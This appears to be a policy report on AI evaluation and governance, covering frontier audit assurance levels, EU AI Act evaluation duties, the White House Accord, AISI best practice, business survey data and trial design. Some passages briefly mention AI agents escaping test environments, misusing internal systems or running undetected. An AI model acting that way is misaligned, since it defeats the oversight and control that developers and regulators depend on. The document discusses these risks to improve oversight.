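The cheaper parts of the proposal avoid most of this problem. AISI maintains Inspect anyway, and a small group could write testing requirements once for many buyers to use. Checking individual firms is closer to what UKAS already does, and BCS and its partners are better placed to train assessors. If AISI also took on that work, it would probably do less of the research that no British company is likely to pay for.

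### Levels of assurance for the leading developers

A developer can call its model independently tested whether an outsider spent an afternoon with the public version or several months with confidential records. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to make this difference clear. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with secure access to non-public information. An auditor would also compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

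Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art, requires auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. At the highest level, AAL-4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

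The audit would cover the whole organisation, because a model can do damage before its release, for example when a developer uses it internally or someone steals it. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change, because an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. A retailer that rents a model could then tell whether a report on its supplier's website still applies.

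Independence is harder to achieve, because audited companies usually choose and pay their auditors. The proposal includes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people moving between auditing and the industry, and a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of listed American companies. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI and could gain from more demand, but their experience also makes them better informed about what companies will show outsiders.

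Even AAL-2 would give limited direct help to most deployers, who would still need to test their own applications. The levels are most useful for risks a deployer cannot examine, such as the developer failing to protect customers' data from its own staff.

### What the EU requires of model evaluations

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must also evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections.

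A company that does not sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must still comply with the Act and show this in some other way. The Commission takes the Code into account when it assesses these alternatives, so the Code also influences companies that have not signed it.

Developers that sign the part on safety and security agree that their model evaluations will have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This would apply, for example, to a test of whether a model can break into a company's network.

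- The result has internal validity if it is true of the test itself. It does not if half the failures happened because the test environment crashed.
- Its external validity is in doubt if the evaluator stopped each attempt after an hour, because a real attacker might let the model run all week and succeed far more often.
- It is reproducible if another team with the same tasks, code and settings gets a consistent result. If the second team gets 45%, at least one of the two has missed something.

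Tests can be hard to make both realistic and repeatable. An exercise in which professional hackers work with the model for several weeks resembles a real attack but can't be repeated exactly, while a fixed set of questions is easy to repeat but may have little to do with what an attacker does. A developer can use both and explain what each contributes. The Code does not set a pass mark, and developers define their own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

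The Code also expects independent outside evaluators to take part in many cases, which raises the same question as in Britain about who is qualified. The AI Office held a workshop on the subject, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a report on it.

### Four responsibilities inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code requires developers to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts and to describe the division in their safety frameworks, so that someone in the company has to act on evaluations.

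| Responsibility | What the work involves | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company manages its risks | A committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks that arise from one's own work | The heads of research and product development |
| Risk support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking on them | A chief risk officer who does not run research or products |
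| Risk assurance | Checking independently that the arrangements work, and reporting to the board | Internal audit, with outside help |

The separation is meant to ensure that the person who wants to launch a product is not the only judge of its safety. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment based on its wording, purpose and place in EU law, and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. It focuses on the division of responsibility, which it finds most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist.

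Commitment 8 also requires developers to give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy attitude to risk. Resources are easier to check than attitude, because an outsider can ask how many people work for the chief risk officer and how much computing power they can use, whereas almost any company can claim to have a healthy attitude.

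The Code does not apply to the retailer, but the retailer can use the four parts to find a gap in its arrangements quickly. The head of customer service owns the risk, and the finance director approved the threshold. Nobody independent checks the weekly count of failures, and the department that does the counting also has to do the extra work when the count reaches eight. Someone from another department could re-read 20 of the conversations each month, which would take about an hour.

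### Biological risk results that regulators cannot compare

The EU's rules require developers to assess and reduce the risk of biological weapons, one of the gravest risks the rules address. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that developers' evaluations of this risk are still difficult to compare. Methods, baselines and reporting formats all differ because the rules leave companies considerable discretion.

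One developer might report that novices completed 30% of a laboratory protocol with its model and 20% with an internet search. Another might report that its model answered 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, compared with 50% for experts. Both differences are ten percentage points, but the first measures uplift and the second knowledge. A regulator cannot tell from these results which model is more dangerous, even if both companies did careful work and followed the Code.

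GovAI identifies two other weaknesses. Evaluations mostly cover the standard public version of a model and less consistently cover trusted access programmes, which may give selected customers a version with different risks. The AI Office also has limited information about how companies monitor and respond to new biological risks.

The report makes nine recommendations, including a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people and a named response for each capability threshold. Naming the response would commit a company to a particular safeguard before it finds that its model has crossed a threshold, much as the retailer's staff must take over refund conversations at 2%. Some recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

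Martino Lena makes a broader version of this criticism. Developers decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would be inexpensive and would help an expert reader, but developers' choices would still differ. For biological risks, where one bad release could have serious consequences, GovAI's common format seems the better minimum.

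### The White House Accord

The American government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord contained no dates at first, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor, reports that on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed deadlines for four of the accord's central goals.

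By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set a January date for board reviews. A company faces no penalty for missing a deadline, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

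Oddly, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first contracts may have to leave open what the auditor will check. Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor with the right skills and no conflict of interest. But the first deadline falls about three months after the signing, and few laws take effect that quickly. Outsiders will be able to confirm the hiring easily. Because a company could hire a reputable firm on time and show it very little, it will matter more whether the auditors can see confidential records, publish an unwelcome finding or delay a release.

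A voluntary document from the White House and leading developers sets out a path towards an industry standard. Supporters of self-regulation have welcomed the general approach. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, Londoño (2026) calls the document "in many ways a positive step", though he thinks it leaves some questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

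### AISI's technical practices

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also takes a voluntary approach, but starts from engineering. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out the practices and controls AISI thinks the leading developers most urgently need. AISI argues that recent progress has outpaced several of the methods companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent harm from an agent that escapes from a test environment or misuses the company's internal systems during development.

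The institute wants to work with developers and others to establish good practice, which could later inform formal technical standards. It says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements", and it has no power to do so. The statement follows the Prime Minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with suitable transparency.

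This sequence makes practical sense because engineers can try out a control, discover that it fails or slows everyone down, and change it within weeks, which is much harder once it is in a standard or a statute. But the companies most willing to take part are likely to be those that already take the risks seriously, and a developer that ignores the exercise loses at most some goodwill.

The main instruments differ a good deal in what they can make anyone do.

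| Instrument | Whom it covers | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU, with further duties for the most powerful | Law | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that choose to sign | A voluntary way to meet the Act's duties | Published in July 2025 |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Promises, with no penalties | First deadline on 31 December 2026 |
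| AISI's best-practice statement | Leading developers that choose to take part | Advice | Published on 12 October 2026 |

California has also passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers the most advanced models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how the state implements it will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. These instruments all concentrate on developers. None of them requires the retailer to test its assistant before launch, though it must obey consumer and data protection law like any other shop.

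### The arguments for compulsion and for voluntary standards

On 18 November, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued for compulsory rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, praises AISI but points out that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It argues that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee thinks a government answerable to Parliament should decide how much risk society accepts.

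The committee's report lists ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, verify safety claims independently, require incident reports and halt a deployment. To fill them, the MPs suggest combining targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The committee says this would support growth as well as safety, because it believes people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. The government can reject the committee's advice.

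The autumn disagreement over access to American models supports the committee's first point, but a British statute might not have helped much. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then release the model there late or not at all. A law would do even less about open-weight models that are already public. These difficulties are one reason the committee also wants an international convention.

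The main argument for voluntary standards is that evaluation methods are still unsettled. If a legislature had required a particular benchmark two years ago, companies might now have to run a test that every leading model passes. Companies may also share more with an institute that cannot punish them, and AISI has obtained a great deal of access this way. The EU's experience gives some support to voluntary standards, since a binding duty to evaluate biological risks has not yet produced results that a regulator can compare.

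The same experience is also a reason not to rely on goodwill. The AI Office can now demand the documents and ask for better ones, while AISI can only ask. Uncertainty about methods affects some duties less than others. A developer can report that an agent escaped from a test, or give an institute two weeks with a model before release, without agreement on how to calculate a confidence interval. The sensible course is to make access and incident reporting compulsory first, and to leave the choice of test to standards that experts can revise. A common reporting format could also become compulsory fairly soon, because it would specify what companies disclose about a test without prescribing which test they run.

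Access powers would give the government more test results, but they would not fill the first gap the committee identified, that nobody has defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Ministers would still have to decide how bad a result must be before they stop a release. If they don't decide this in advance, they will have to do it in a hurry while a company waits to launch.

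## How far official guidance has entered everyday practice

Few laws make an ordinary company test an AI product before launch, so official frameworks and testing software spread mainly by choice. It is useful to know how many organisations have a written policy, how many test or check their systems, and how many have changed a decision because of what they found. Asking whether they use a particular framework would reveal less, because a company may check its AI carefully without having heard of NIST, or copy the four functions of NIST's framework into a policy that nobody reads.

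### Policies and checks in business

The best figures come from Britain. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, draws on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses between January and April, followed by longer interviews with 50 of them. Saxton (2026), in *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't*, summarises the results for businesses with five or more employees. The share using AI rose from 16% to 32% in a year. Of those using it, 81% said that a person contributed to the output or checked at least some of it, down from 84% in 2025.

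"Checking" here includes a manager skimming an AI-written email before sending it, and would also include the retailer's staff reading 400 test conversations. The 81% is therefore an upper limit on the share of AI users that carry out anything like the tests in official guidance, and the true share is probably far lower.

The share of AI-using businesses that reported a check fell from 84% to 81%, which could easily be chance, although Saxton, who publishes his own list of AI controls, emphasises it. The first survey included 700 businesses that used AI and the second about 1,100, so even with simple random samples the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of about half a point. The growth in AI use matters more. Even if the average user's habits have hardly changed, the share of all businesses using AI without reporting any check more than doubled, from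 about 2.6% in 2025 (16% of 16%) to about 6.1% in 2026 (19% of 32%).

Saxton also points out that 8% of medium-sized businesses using AI reported no checking, compared with under 1% of large ones. He guesses that medium-sized companies spread AI across several teams before giving anyone authority over it. But if 19% of all businesses using AI did not report a check, most of them must have fewer than 50 employees, unless many could not answer the question. The smallest companies are the least likely to have a governance team, and official guidance is rarely written for them.

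Estimates of how many companies have a policy vary widely. EY (2026), an accounting and consulting firm that sells assurance, surveyed senior executives about AI governance and found that controls were not keeping pace with the technology. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) gives the main figures. *Businesses boost AI spending as governance lags behind* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey for the Business Transformation World Summit, an industry event.

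| Question | Answer | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a written policy? | 98% have one | 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion |
| | 46% have one; 27% have none and plan none | 185 leaders of business transformation |
| | Most have none | The 50 British businesses interviewed at length |
| Does anyone check the AI? | 81% report some human input or checking | British businesses that use AI |
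| Did anyone bypass the policy? | 47% did at some point, to meet a launch deadline | The 202 US decision-makers |
| Do formal reviews find anything? | 92% found problems, and reviews changed launch decisions | Those of the 202 whose companies carry out such reviews |

The figures of 98% and 46% are compatible, because a company worth a billion dollars has lawyers, auditors and shareholders who expect a policy. The British survey is the only one of the three with a representative sample, and its 50 interviews are too few for a percentage. Saxton quotes its description of responsible use as "typically informal and evolving". That description also fits a company where everyone knows that the office manager reads the chatbot's letters before they go out. A small firm can manage some risks well that way, as long as the office manager is there to check.

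The American figures show that a policy can have little effect. If 98% of the companies have one and 47% have bypassed governance, at least 45% have bypassed governance despite having a policy. About a quarter (26%) also said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents running in their own systems, and a company cannot apply its policy to agents it does not know about.

The result for formal reviews is much more encouraging, because it is the only one of these figures that links an assessment to a decision. However, EY has a commercial interest in such reviews, and companies probably choose their most worrying projects for them. A "changed decision" might also be anything from a cancelled launch to a new sentence in the instructions. Still, if reviews were just for show, they would presumably find fewer problems.

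### Audits of American government departments

The guidance is voluntary for businesses, but US federal agencies have had binding instructions for several years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits them for Congress, examined their progress in December 2023. According to Biometric Update's *US agencies not complying with AI laws and rules*, 15 agencies had to correct their lists of AI uses and 12 were behind on other duties, including governance requirements. Some of the listed projects did not involve AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues the instructions, was also behind, and GAO recommended that it produce guidance the law already required.

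OMB later set a stricter rule, telling agencies to adopt a minimum set of practices for "high-impact" uses of AI by 3 April 2026 or stop those uses. The practices include testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm and training for staff. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Some had met the requirements, others had work left or had reclassified some of their uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

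An agency that hurriedly mislabelled a meeting-notes tool as high-impact should reclassify it. But reclassification is also the easiest way to comply, because a use that is no longer high-impact needs none of the tests. An outsider can tell whether a change corrects a mistake or avoids the tests only by reading the agency's reasons, so it makes sense for auditors to start with the uses that changed category shortly before the deadline.

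Agencies are also poor at sharing what they learn from buying AI. OMB wants them to do this through a repository developed by GSA, the federal purchasing agency. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended that agencies collect such lessons and apply them to later purchases. Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the defence, homeland security and veterans' departments, and GSA itself, were not prepared to contribute. Their policies did not require anyone to gather the lessons. This matters because agencies' reported use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

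The American record suggests that binding rules with deadlines get more done than voluntary ones, since at least some agencies finished the work. It does not show how good the tests were, and an agency could complete and file its impact assessment without changing its plans for the system.

### Scores for the leading developers

The companies that build the most capable models have more expertise than any government department, and many have published safety frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

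They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. They call this score the peer ceiling.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The peer ceiling is more informative than the median. Developers can fairly object that AI risk management is too young to be expected to match nuclear power, which may explain why even the best practice in risk analysis reaches only 39%. It cannot explain the 55-point gap in governance, where other industries have decades of experience and at least one competitor has already made each of the better commitments. Developers could appoint a senior executive dedicated to risk and involve internal auditors without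 any advance in the science of evaluation. But the median score for having such an executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

Much of the wording also leaves companies free to do as they like. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Some commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear justification. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so the baseline moves.

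These scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that their scoring was subjective and checked more for the presence of a commitment than for its quality. One of them, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier work that supplied the criteria, so a different team might have arrived at different percentages. The scores are also a year old. The low marks for vagueness are the most reliable, because a reader can check them against the text, and a vague promise is a weakness however carefully the company behaves. The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes most risk management in the wider field as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to turn some practices into law.

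### Tools, staff and suppliers

One explanation for the gap is that most tools test models rather than the systems that organisations run. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 academic papers. Of these measures, 57% assessed the model, 43% its output, 25% how people interact with the output and 16% the data, with some covering more than one part of a system. Few measures took account of interactions between parts. Nearly half concerned fairness, and these would not help the retailer find invented refund policies.

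The papers date from 2023 or earlier, and public bodies have since noticed the problem. Singapore's Starter Kit starts from the application, as did Singapore's and NIST's pilots, although Singapore AISI still wrote in July 2026 that much evaluation research had focused on models. That focus probably explains why some willing companies could not find a suitable test, but it cannot explain missing policies, since a company can write down who is responsible for its chatbot without any software.

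Government testing of models may even lead buyers to do fewer checks of their own, if they mistake it for an endorsement. An article in the business magazine Raconteur warns that AISI does not assess how a model will behave in a particular organisation, and that the deployer remains responsible. Yet the same article suggests that the institute can provide a "trusted vendor" stamp, though AISI has said from the start that it does not do this.

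A shortage of skilled people is a better-supported explanation. In the first British survey, *AI Adoption Research*, 54% of the 700 businesses using AI said limited skills or knowledge had hindered them from using it more widely. Among medium-sized businesses the figure was 64%. Only 25% mentioned cost. The question was about adoption, not testing, but a company without the skills to use AI is unlikely to have the skills to evaluate it. Access to experts is also one of the six problems GAO found in federal purchasing, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

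Cost matters more when testing the most advanced models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 test runs, and that a single pass through one benchmark can cost $2,829. AISI says some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), while faster releases leave less time to run them.

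The retailer could afford these prices. The leaderboard's runs cost $1.84 each on average. At that rate, 400 conversations would cost about $740, though short chats about refunds would probably cost less. In another comparison that Hugging Face describes, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the testers had set up the agents.

France's institute, INESIA, has written official guidance for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. According to the AI Security Institute, it recommends starting from the decision, running light tests first to see whether a deeper look is justified, and clearly stating the limits in any report. The retailer could begin by reading 50 conversations, which takes two and a half hours. If the assistant were inventing policies in 10% of conversations, the staff would have about a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one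 case, and they could fix the fault before paying for a longer test.

This is good advice, and it deals with the part of the shortage that evaluators can control. But a light test still needs someone who can tell a wrong answer from a right one. The Network's members also say that evaluators with limited resources should keep some quality checks, such as reading transcripts for serious faults (AISI), which limits how far a test can be scaled back. A shortage of money also cannot explain why nearly half of the very rich companies in the American survey had bypassed their own rules.

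Suppliers' secrecy is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. It obstructs monitoring, as NIST's workshops found, and some deeper assessments. Biometric Update lists protections for government data and intellectual property among GAO's six problems, and gives the example of officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency who could not share certain outputs of a geospatial model. But the retailer can ask its own assistant 400 questions without any confidential information. In the British survey, only 6% of AI users mentioned the related complaint of being tied to one supplier.

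GAO reported that in some cases suppliers introduced AI to agencies that had not set any specific requirements for it. Even with full access to the product, such an agency may not know what to test, because nobody has written down what the product is supposed to do. The agency then tends to treat what the supplier demonstrates as the requirement.

### Thresholds, ageing guidance and incentives

An organisation that has tested its system still needs to know what result would be bad enough to act on. Rismani and colleagues found little guidance on meaningful thresholds in the academic literature. All twelve developers scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and Stelling and colleagues note that the developers' thresholds often depend on words like "severe", with no measurable condition. ExecutiveGov reports that GAO has asked OMB for more guidance on performance metrics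 and on evaluating models. For a similar reason, some of the British interviewees wanted a recognisable certification mark or government-led standards.

The lack of thresholds is the most convincing explanation for tests that change nothing. Suppose two managers each find six invented policies in 400 conversations, a rate of 1.5%. The manager whose risk register sets a 2% limit knows what the result means for the launch. The manager without a limit has to argue about whether 1.5% is acceptable, usually a few days before launch and against colleagues who have already announced the date. Most people would lose that argument or avoid it. This explanation is plausible, but the surveys don't test it, since none compares companies that set limits beforehand with companies that did not.

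Guidance also goes out of date, sometimes for political reasons. GAO recounts that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to more than 100 requirements for federal agencies, and that President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Agencies had about 15 months to build procedures around the order. After that experience, an official could reasonably wait before starting on the next set of rules.

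In the EY survey, 91% of companies were trying out or using agents, and roughly half of these had not updated their governance to cover them. But the basic official advice has been fairly stable. NIST's draft revision keeps the same four functions as in 2023, and naming an owner, listing the systems and setting a review date would have been sensible under every version. The pace of change is therefore a much weaker excuse for an empty risk register than for an old benchmark.

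The remaining explanation is incentives, for which the evidence is fairly direct. The 47% who bypassed governance did so to meet a launch deadline, even though they had a policy and presumably people who understood it. The British interviewees accepted that responsibility for AI's mistakes rests with the person using it, but most had still not written a policy. Writing and following one takes time now, whereas accepting responsibility in principle requires no work until a customer complains.

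Customers could change this by asking for test results as well as for AI. A London construction firm interviewed for the first British survey described its approach to new technology as "just going with the flow" and "primarily client led". Such a firm would probably learn to test if its clients asked for results. Unclear liability discourages testing, because a firm that hopes its supplier would be liable has less reason to check. An architecture practice in the same survey wondered who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building's design.

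Stelling and colleagues point out that California's law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a leading developer violates its own framework. A developer can reduce its risk of a fine by keeping its promises or by making vaguer ones, such as "we may consider pausing", which is almost impossible to violate. The study doesn't show that any company weakened its framework for this reason, but the possibility that one could is a good argument for setting some minimum content for frameworks by law.

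The explanations apply to different stages. Small businesses without a policy seem mainly to lack knowledge and time. Companies that have a policy but don't test their AI lack people who can adapt a test to their product, and for many of them suitable tools have appeared only recently. When companies test their AI and then launch it whatever the results, the more likely causes are missing thresholds and weak incentives, and another free framework would do little to fix either.

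### Where light assessment is enough

Part of the gap may not be a problem. Many businesses use AI to draft emails, tidy up notes or suggest headlines, and a person reads the result before it is used. Fully assessing every such tool would waste time that the business could spend assessing riskier ones.

A rough calculation supports this view. Suppose a company's meeting-notes tool makes 20 mistakes a month, and staff take five minutes to correct each one. At £20 an hour, the mistakes cost about £33 a month. Reading 400 test cases at three minutes each would take 20 hours and cost £400, so even if the test led to a perfect repair, the company would need a year to recover the money. The same £400 is cheap for the retailer, whose assistant causes an estimated £9,000 of losses a month.

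People who evaluate AI in the field seem to work much as INESIA advises, starting from the decision they need to make. IDinsight's *How AI evaluation works in practice* (February 2026) describes organisations that focused on getting enough clarity, at the right time, to decide whether to continue, adapt or pause, rather than working through the levels of an evaluation framework in order. Their assessments were unfinished by the framework's standard, but they had answered the question they needed to answer.

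If this is right, the surveys exaggerate the gap, because they give an unchecked headline generator the same weight as an unchecked medical summary. Researchers would get a better measure by asking each company what its riskiest use of AI is and whether anyone has tested it.

A weakness of this argument is that whoever decides which uses are low-risk often benefits from the answer. The federal agencies that reclassified their AI uses show that this decision can be used to avoid the rules. Uses also change. A manager might start relying on the meeting-notes tool as the record of a disciplinary hearing, where an invented sentence could lead to someone losing their job, while the company's list still describes the tool as a convenience. Light assessment is proportionate when the company writes down why the use is low-risk and what change would prompt a reassessment. This takes perhaps ten minutes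 per tool, so even very small firms can do it.

### Whether following the guidance reduces harm

Evidence that people use guidance is easier to find than evidence that it protects anyone. Apollo Research's move to Inspect shows that specialists find the software useful, and Singapore's pilot shows that testers can work with real products. Neither measures how many harmful answers customers were spared. EY's figures for formal reviews are closer to evidence of protection, because a changed launch decision could prevent harm, but the review might also have delayed a harmless product.

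In the same survey, 36% of companies had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects, and at least 34% had both an incident and a policy. These figures do not show whether policies reduce incidents, because only about four of the 202 companies had no policy, far too few for a comparison. Companies with policies may also be better at noticing incidents.

A simple before-and-after study would be misleading too. If the retailer's rate of invented policies fell from 3% to 1.5% in the year after it adopted the Starter Kit, the reason might be that the supplier had released a better model. Companies also tend to adopt guidance after something has gone badly wrong, and an unusually bad month is normally followed by a better one even if nothing changes. The study needs a comparison group that goes through the same year without the guidance.

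Researchers could use the federal deadline to compare complaints and errors in AI systems whose agencies finished the required practices by April with those in systems whose agencies finished months later. Agencies that finished early are probably better run, so the researchers would have to compare how much complaints and errors changed in each group rather than how many there were. They would also need records from before the deadline, which may be hard to get from agencies that don't collect lessons from their own purchases.

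A randomised trial would give a much clearer answer for ordinary products, and it need not be expensive. A trade association could recruit retailers that are about to launch a customer-service assistant and give a randomly chosen half of them the Starter Kit and a day's help. The other half would receive the kit and the help six months later. After three months, graders would read 400 real conversations from each retailer, without knowing which group it was in, and count the policies the assistant had made up.

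The number of companies needed in each group follows from a standard formula, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% level:

companies per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the reduction the researchers want to detect and σ² is the variance of the companies' measured failure rates, with rates in percentage points. Suppose the average rate without help is 2% and the companies' true rates have a standard deviation of 1 point. Reading only 400 conversations from each company adds 0.49 to the variance, so σ² is 1 + 0.49 = 1.49.

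| Effect of the guidance | Companies in total | Hours of reading | Cost at £20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the rate, from 2% to 1% | 48 | 960 | £19,200 |
| Cuts it by a quarter, from 2% to 1.5% | 188 | 3,760 | £75,200 |

The reading for the larger trial would cost less than 1% of Britain's £11 million assurance fund, although recruiting 188 retailers would add substantially to the cost. Reading more conversations from fewer companies would be a poor way to save money, because most of the variation is between companies. With 800 conversations from each, the smaller trial would still need 40 companies, and the reading would rise to 1,600 hours.

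Researchers should count every retailer in the group it was assigned to, including those that never opened the kit. Otherwise the trial would show only how well the guidance works for diligent companies. If half the retailers ignored the kit, that would be one of the most useful findings, and a second trial could test whether more of them would use it if it were shorter or if a buyer required it. The graders should also follow up with some customers who received false answers, to count harm that doesn't appear in the retailer's accounts.

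Two complications are specific to AI. Several retailers may rent the same model, and if one reports a fault that the supplier then fixes, the comparison group benefits too, which would make the guidance look less effective than it is. A trial also takes most of a year, by which time the kit and the models will have changed. The exact size of the effect would soon be out of date, but a finding about whether small companies can use such a kit at all would probably stay relevant for longer.

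No trial of this kind could show whether safety frameworks prevent a catastrophe, because catastrophes are rare and it would be unethical to assign a developer to a control group without a framework. Researchers would have to rely on earlier signs, such as whether a test result ever delayed a release, how often agents escaped from test environments, and how quickly anyone noticed. Developers already hold most of this information, and the incident reports that governments have begun to request could make some of it public.
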